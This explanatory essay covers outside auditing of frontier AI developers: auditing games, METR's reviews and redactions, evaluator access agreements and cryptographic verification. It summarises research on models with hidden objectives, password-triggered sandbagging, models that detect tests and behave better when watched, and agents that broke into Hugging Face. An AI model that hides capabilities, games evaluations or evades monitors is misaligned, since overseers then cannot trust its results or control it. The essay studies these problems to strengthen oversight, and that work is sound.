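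Auditors could do most of this work by running their programs on the developer's computers, without having their own copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access. They add that employees may pose a bigger risk of leaks to competitors than auditors do, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

### A search for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the best-known experiment on what auditors can find. They gave a model the secret aim of getting high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a chatbot's replies during training. First they trained it on invented documents that described odd biases in these programs, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these supposed biases. It also exploited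 others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired the general aim. Finally, they trained it not to admit any of this.

Four teams looked for something wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. One technique from this work is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal things it has learned to conceal only when it answers as the assistant.

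The experiment shows that auditors can discover a concealed objective without being told what to look for. It is much weaker evidence that access explains why three teams succeeded and one failed. If access were irrelevant and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also contained documents describing the behaviour the teams were looking for, and there might be no such documents if a model picked up its goal by accident.

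The game is also hard to repeat, because people can't play again once they know the answer (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

### When deeper access didn't help

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who had the weights of every model and still did badly. Sandbagging means a model conceals how capable it is, so that its score on a test for dangerous abilities is too low. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify which ones did.

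The sandbagger called Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless its input began with a password. Oak imitated a smaller model only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. The other three models were harmless, but the builders had made them look suspicious. One used too many double negatives, and another sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic.

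The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged two or three. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact deceptive. A probe had pointed to deception in Cedar, but the probes also gave false alarms on harmless models, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

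The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and they caught it. They also cleared one harmless model but became less suspicious of Oak. They finished with two correct judgments out of five. They ran out of time to retrain Oak on a hacking exercise, which would probably have exposed it.

Retraining worked better for measuring ability than for detecting deceit. Training on one correct example of a task brought both sandbaggers up to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This hardly matters for many safety claims. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can break into a network needs its highest score and doesn't need to know why an earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend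 such retraining as a short-term precaution. They warn that models with a built-in password may be easier to bring up to full performance than models that sandbag without being built to. They also warn that one audit team and ten models (counting a practice round) are too few to estimate detection rates.

AuditBench avoids the problem of repetition by using an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For example, one version subtly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. They combined two methods of teaching each behaviour with two methods of training the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation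 it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if at least one was correct.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Its best result, 58%, came from a tool that used a second AI model to write many varied snippets of text for the target to continue. This counts as black-box because it doesn't require access to the target's internals, though many hosted chatbots don't let customers bypass the chat format this way.

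No tool that read or altered the models' internals did as well as that. One, meant to make the models more honest, reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. With a model biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from one in 16 attempts to eight, but two black-box tools raised them to 15. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and their training had penalised confessions. The agent's average success rate on those was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

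These results may understate the value of white-box access, because the agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. For example, in the model that cheated at programming, the autoencoder picked out features about the input formats of programming contests, but the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have got much more from the same tools. The agent also couldn't search the training data, which the winning teams in the 2025 experiment could do.

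### Models that recognise tests

Testers usually assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in normal use. This assumption is becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports recognition rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for a later experimental model. He also describes models searching for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

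A safety test can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on this with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed the passages of o3's reasoning that raised the possibility of a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with black-box access couldn't run this experiment, because it involves editing the model's reasoning.

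Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough. Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it recognized it was being tested. Apollo Research reports that the rate of recognition was 6.5% for cases the model didn't put into words and 0.8% for cases it did. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to activations, retraining and versions of models with fewer safeguards. It has an interest in this because such evaluations are its business, but its figures support the request.

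Models' ability to recognize tests has already undermined at least one audit. According to *igor ivanov's shortform*, Apollo received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026 and cited this ability as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model. It also makes reassuring results weaker evidence of safety. The UK AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the test scenarios from real use.

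O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends giving evaluators more access, keeping models' reasoning readable, and strengthening safeguards after release. Stronger safeguards are useful even if nobody solves the testing problem, because they don't depend on correctly predicting the model's behaviour.

### Auditing before the model is finished

Most outside evaluators get a model shortly before its release, if they get it then at all. By then the company may have been using it internally for months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so an audit of the products OpenAI was selling that month would not have revealed them.

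Some problems may be easier to see during training than afterwards. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of a developer that notices sinister reasoning in a half-trained model and trains it on some examples of nicer reasoning. The sinister reasoning disappears, but a few weeks later the developer notices something else and does the same. Each correction is sensible, but together they may teach the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and testing the final version would reveal nothing wrong.

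Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the training process in stages:

- They could test intermediate versions of the model, or send tests for the developer to run.
- They could inspect the data and the tasks that the developer used in training, perhaps only for a short period in which the model's behaviour changed.
- They could review a log of what the developer noticed and how it responded.

The work could run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A developer can protect a large dataset fairly easily by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. But an auditor who learns a new training technique will remember it after leaving, and then only a nondisclosure agreement protects it.

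Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, is easier to detect during training. Nobody has seen a fully developed case emerge outside an experiment, so nobody knows how to test for one, even with perfect access. Apollo still thinks auditors should start practising, on old training runs if necessary.

Testing is also worth continuing after a model's release. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing again when a developer gives a model new tools, such as web search, or when outsiders discover ways to get better performance from it.

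### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and scope into four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible, and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, including its written reasoning and versions without filters; some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Now; about $300,000–600,000 |
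| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of logs and training data, interviews | That the parts they didn't sample are similar, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment; $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; the weights of all models, the training data, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
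| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

Only the first level was feasible when the paper was written, and even that gives the auditor more than a customer gets. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach that level. The later dates depend on investment. The date for level 3 looks optimistic, since the paper calls that level at least very difficult today.

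A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion could be accurate and still give a false impression of the company. The developer may have a more dangerous model that only its staff use, or may relax a filter the week after the audit. Thieves may be able to copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and run them without filters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistaking a finding about one part for a finding about the whole. Audits at higher levels reduce these errors by covering more of the company for longer.

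An auditor also needs more access to detect lies than to detect mistakes. An auditor at level 2 repeats some of the company's tests and would probably notice if the company had reported only flattering results. But a company determined to hide a large training run could still do so. An auditor would have a good chance of finding it only at level 3, which involves checking the company's records of how it used all its computing power.

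### Why publication might not be enough

If developers published more, outsiders might seem to have less need of auditors. Brundage and colleagues reply that transparency alone can't give people well-founded trust in the most advanced systems. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. People should trust a developer's safety claims only as far as the evidence supports them.
2. Some of the evidence has to stay confidential.
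3. Much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret.
4. Companies that check their own work have a reason to go easy on themselves.
5. So well-founded trust requires independent experts who can see evidence that the public can't.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of instructions for making weapons and descriptions of how a company guards its weights, but developers could stretch it to cover almost anything. The error rates of OpenAI's child-safety classifier were useful to outsiders and revealed very little sensitive information. A developer that agreed to an audit might use the audit as an excuse to stop publishing figures like these. The premise is also weaker for open-weight models, which Brundage and colleagues mostly leave aside, because any expert can download the weights and test them.

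The need for expertise doesn't by itself favour confidential audits. Thousands of experts outside AI companies can examine published evidence, including some whom no developer would hire. CAISI needed no special access to dispute DeepSeek's account of how its V4 Pro model compared with American ones. This premise supports confidential auditing only when combined with the second, because experts can interpret only the evidence they can see.

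Auditors paid by the companies they audit invite the same suspicion as companies that judge their own work. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and at level 3 they want someone other than the developer to pay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders do. It therefore describes outside assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement, and Brundage and colleagues agree.

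Even if all four premises are true, readers of an audit still need some published information. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. The statement "An independent auditor found no serious problems" could be published after a week of asking questions or after a year inside the company.

Readers also need to know how good the auditors are. The team that recommended Cedar were independent experts with access to the model's weights, and they were wrong. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of faults, like the best tool in AuditBench, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. Auditors could measure their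 detection rates on models with planted faults and publish the results without revealing anything about a client.

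## Confidential reviews by outside evaluators, and what gets redacted

Since 2025 several AI developers have let outside evaluators read unpublished material and question staff, usually on condition that the developer can redact secrets from what the evaluators publish. METR has done much of this work. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its earlier tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it didn't yet have formal agreements guaranteeing access.

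### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low "sabotage risk". This is the risk that a model acting by itself would do something that later contributed to a catastrophe, such as hiding a weakness in the company's code. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received an unredacted draft on 20 August. The team also received an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of raw test data, and could question staff in a shared Slack channel. It finished its review ten weeks later.

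METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers and so couldn't repeat them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished its review. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers, but one interview is a weak check. If one in five employees knew that an answer was false, interviewing one at random would miss the problem 80% of the time. Interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

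The checklist did uncover a mistake, and such questions can do that even when a developer answers honestly. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic redacted short passages about how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next and how its internal research is going, and it marked each gap in the text. METR had to judge how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything missing bore on METR's disagreements with the report. METR approved of the redactions. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much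 more computing had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic mentioned in the public version that METR had seen this material. But METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimates, so its readers had to rely on Anthropic for them.

A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the purpose was to prevent leaks, and Anthropic made no changes to the text. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems by then. Someone who read only the final versions would therefore underestimate both the flaws in Anthropic's first draft and the usefulness of the review.

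METR agreed that the risk was very low, although it thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims "instinctively", without writing any reasoning that would reveal them. METR also admitted that its practices at the time wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. Its conclusion depended on Anthropic being honest, an assumption that auditors at the higher AI Assurance Levels try to avoid.

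In March 2026 METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. It published separate reviews of Anthropic's original report and a revised one, and told readers to rely on the first review, so Anthropic's corrections no longer hid the errors in its original report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak and knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR based its confidence partly on weeks of use without a major incident, which anyone could observe.

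METR was harsher in May. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, citing among other evidence a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed in the end because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

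Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which Anthropic had only summarised. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material. A report with no redactions can therefore give readers less evidence than one with many, and readers may not notice, because omissions from a summary aren't marked.

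### Four companies and two visits to OpenAI

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, during a one-month assessment window. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's summary of the terms. METR wrote each company a private report. The company then decided which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but it had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

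Rules about withdrawing from such an exercise can matter as much as rules about redaction. If a company can read its private report and then withdraw without METR announcing it, the companies with the most alarming reports have the most reason to withdraw. The public report could then make the industry look safer than it is, even if it is accurate about every company it covers.

METR's inquiry after the Hugging Face break-in was much shorter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra are METR employees, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was a METR contractor. According to Semafor, they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if all three investigators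 were there every day, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to read them all.

The investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them admitting that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers, and quotes Greenblatt complaining that the results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. OpenAI initially invited the investigators for only two days but later let them return twice.

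OpenAI could redact *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, although the investigators said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could cut what it disliked, and could refuse access or withdraw free tokens in future. OpenAI did have these powers, but it let the investigators publish a finding that contradicted its public explanation of why its agents had attacked. So the company's control didn't determine the result, though it may have influenced the investigators in ways that outsiders can't see.

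OpenAI had stricter terms for a test of its monitoring systems that began in July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose whether it had done so.

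Readers benefit a lot if evaluators have the right to reveal that a redaction exists. Suppose evaluators carry out ten reviews and find a serious flaw in three, and the developer deletes the flaw from two of those three public summaries. Readers then see nine reassuring summaries, two of which (22%) omit a serious flaw, and they can't tell which two. If the evaluators can say that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers know which two summaries to distrust and can rely more on the other seven. The developer can still keep the details of the flaws secret.

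Evaluators can often describe what they redacted without revealing much of it. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out, including details of its checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. On 15 October, later that week, Anthropic announced terms that gave METR considerable freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged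 information or model architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what they conceal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

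This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

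Anthropic has good reason to be careful about publishing details of biological weapons, but it could protect those details by redacting them, without a right to block the whole review. As long as it has both rights, a favourable review from the lowest tier is weak evidence, because readers don't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. If SecureBio publishes serious criticism, readers will learn more about the approval rule from that than from any description of it.

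### The acceleration report

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The project began before Anthropic announced the tiers, and Anthropic's right to redact was much broader. METR wanted to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which could make dangerous abilities appear sooner than safety researchers and governments expect.

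In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's account of its access to Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses. It also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

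METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, also very uncertain, that AI's share was about 80%. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since employees had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

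Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in a system card, but confidential data from its unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The difference is well within the margin of error, as METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The report also disclosed models that few outsiders can have known existed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October.

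METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on material that Anthropic had removed. It included a table listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

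Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what is driving the acceleration would give other developers a road map and worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also admits that the information is commercially sensitive.

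If Anthropic's speed comes from a few techniques that rivals could copy, McCandlish's safety argument is a good one. But it is an argument against telling the public and competitors, and doesn't rule out telling a government. Zvi wants Congress to see the full report and repeats a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A second team of evaluators could also read all 100 pages and publish only whether they agree with METR.

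### What readers can infer when they can't see the evidence

Redactions in the November report often prevent readers from judging for themselves whether the evidence supports the conclusion, so they have to consider how far to trust METR. In its redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public must depend on its judgment much more than would be ideal for such important questions. It adds that the redacted evidence is open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how it all fits together.

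Readers of an outside review can rely on the evaluator's judgment, but they still have to trust the developer, because the evaluator works from the developer's records. METR's closest contacts at Anthropic were two researchers who collected data for METR and did some of the analysis. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Anthropic's data was honest and complete, and 90% sure that METR would interpret such data correctly. If these judgments are independent, the reader should be only 81% sure of both.

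The public evidence supports METR's main estimate, since the 1.9 figure METR could publish is close to its overall judgment of about 2. The estimate is also more credible because METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People tend to demand better evidence for a surprising conclusion than for one they already believe, so METR is less likely to have read its own expectations into the data.

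The redactions are a bigger problem for METR's forecast. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the project and isn't confident in the result. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outside experts on computing or training data might have spotted a mistake in it, and METR was least sure of this part of the report and most needed their help with it.

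Readers can also ask who would benefit from a conclusion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and investors might be pleased to hear that the company's progress had doubled in speed. The same day, METR published a less flattering review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR based the review on the public version of the report, a private version and other unpublished data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

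When the August report appeared, Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* found it mildly reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers without access could not test that assumption, but METR could, and its review found that the public version gave too mild an impression on this subject. Anthropic's redactions again kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, so readers cannot tell precisely how far off that impression was.

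### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
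|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
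| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Few published terms; its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors still get far more access than a customer does. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying they can use some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions from partway through training. A team that can study unfinished models could catch problems that later training would hide.

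Critics have concentrated on who the assessors can talk to. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

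OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But an employee with bad news might not want the company to know about the request, especially after the dismissal of the three safety researchers. METR's arrangement at Anthropic in 2025 was better in this respect because METR could set up interviews privately, though it managed only one.

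Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could confirm this from the system's logs and publish it. If the logs were missing, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

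The attestation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misremember. It also lets the company decide whether its employees' testimony can count as evidence when nothing else backs it up, which is when testimony matters most. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused an attestation should take this more seriously than ordinary silence, since the company would have considered a specific claim and chosen not to stand behind it, but they couldn't safely assume the claim was true.

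The rules on redactions are better for readers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it couldn't answer.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over so much of what it covers, or let it set different terms for each assessor. The article also reports that OpenAI approves the members of many of the research teams. Thezvi is more positive. He praises the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, though he agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

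### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for evaluations. It relies on donations and, according to its *Updates*, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It can therefore afford to lose a client more easily than a firm that depends on audit fees.

METR still needs resources from developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. An evaluator that annoyed a developer could lose these and the chance to learn anything at the next review. METR has criticized Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that this risk hasn't silenced it. But the public can't see when a developer decides not to invite an evaluator. METR doesn't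 need an invitation to test open-weight models, and it has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. In both cases, outsiders work inside the company long enough to learn how it really operates. But bank examiners represent the government and have legal powers to demand documents and corrections, and a bank can't choose or remove them. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can't order the company to do anything.

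Unlike American bank examiners, METR can publish its findings. The examiners' reports and the ratings they give banks are confidential by law. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and its depositors hadn't known about them. The supervisors had access and legal power, but didn't make the bank fix its problems in time. METR has to rely on publicity, which works only if customers, investors or politicians respond to what it publishes. Extensive redactions therefore weaken METR more than they would weaken a bank examiner, who can act on secret evidence.

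METR's prominence creates another weakness, because a flaw in one of its methods can affect many reviews. If a method is wrong 20% of the time and METR uses it in five reviews, the chance that all five are wrong could be as high as 20%. If five evaluators with unrelated methods each had that error rate, the chance would be about 0.03%. OpenAI may have reduced this risk by choosing four organisations with different specialities, but they are examining different questions and so won't often check one another's answers.

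Developers have a reasonable objection to letting in many more people. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking their secrets to rivals. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR has still had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they didn't obtain any sensitive information, but a developer deciding whether to share its model architecture would also have to consider future attempts.

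## Checking claims by cryptography and secure hardware

If a developer could prove a claim about its model without giving the auditor the weights, the auditor couldn't leak them, and a break-in at its office would do much less harm. Cryptography makes such proofs possible for some claims. Secure hardware does the same job with less computation, but people then have to trust the hardware.

Trask and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, named the general idea structured transparency. It means deciding exactly who learns what and enforcing that with technical tools, instead of choosing between publishing something and hiding it. A sniffer dog at an airport is a low-tech example, because the police learn whether a suitcase contains explosives without seeing the clothes in it. The framework covers whether the inputs stay private, whether the output reveals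 them, whether anyone can verify the inputs and the output, and who controls the arrangement. Trask and colleagues say the tools aren't complete solutions on their own.

Suppose a developer claims that its deployed model refuses 97% of 1,000 harmful requests that an auditor has written and kept secret. The developer doesn't want to give the auditor the weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the requests early and train the model on them. Customers want to know that the model they use is the one that got the score.

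### Fixing the model before the test

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its weights, called a commitment. It can compute this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same fingerprint, so the commitment binds the developer to one set of weights.

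A closed developer also mixes a secret random number into the commitment. Without it, anyone who suspected that a supposedly new model was really a public one could compute the public model's fingerprint and compare it with the commitment. This comparison is useful for an open-weight model, so its developer can leave the random number out.

The auditor sends the requests only after the developer has committed to the model's weights. The auditor can also commit to its list of requests, so that it can't later swap in easier or harder ones. The developer then runs the model and returns 1,000 replies, each with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor reads the replies and counts 970 refusals. If the developer used another AI model to count the refusals, it would have to prove that model's outputs too.

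### How a proof can be shorter than the work

Producing a reply takes many billions of multiplications, mostly in the form of multiplying one large table of numbers (a matrix) by another. A mathematical shortcut lets someone check such a product without redoing it. Suppose the developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. The auditor picks a random list of *n* numbers, *r*, and checks whether

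*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Recomputing the product the ordinary way takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications, but this check takes only 3*n*<sup>2</sup>. When *n* is 10,000, the check takes 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If *C* is wrong anywhere and the auditor picks each number in *r* at random from two billion possibilities, the chance that the check will miss the error is at most one in two billion.

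The auditor still needs all three matrices for this check, and one of them would contain the secret weights. In a full proof system, the developer commits to the weights and all the intermediate numbers, and the auditor sees only a few random combinations of them. A zero-knowledge proof also masks those combinations with random numbers, so the auditor learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The developer can use a hash of its commitments to determine which combinations to reveal, so that it can't pick convenient ones and anyone can check the proof later without contacting the developer.

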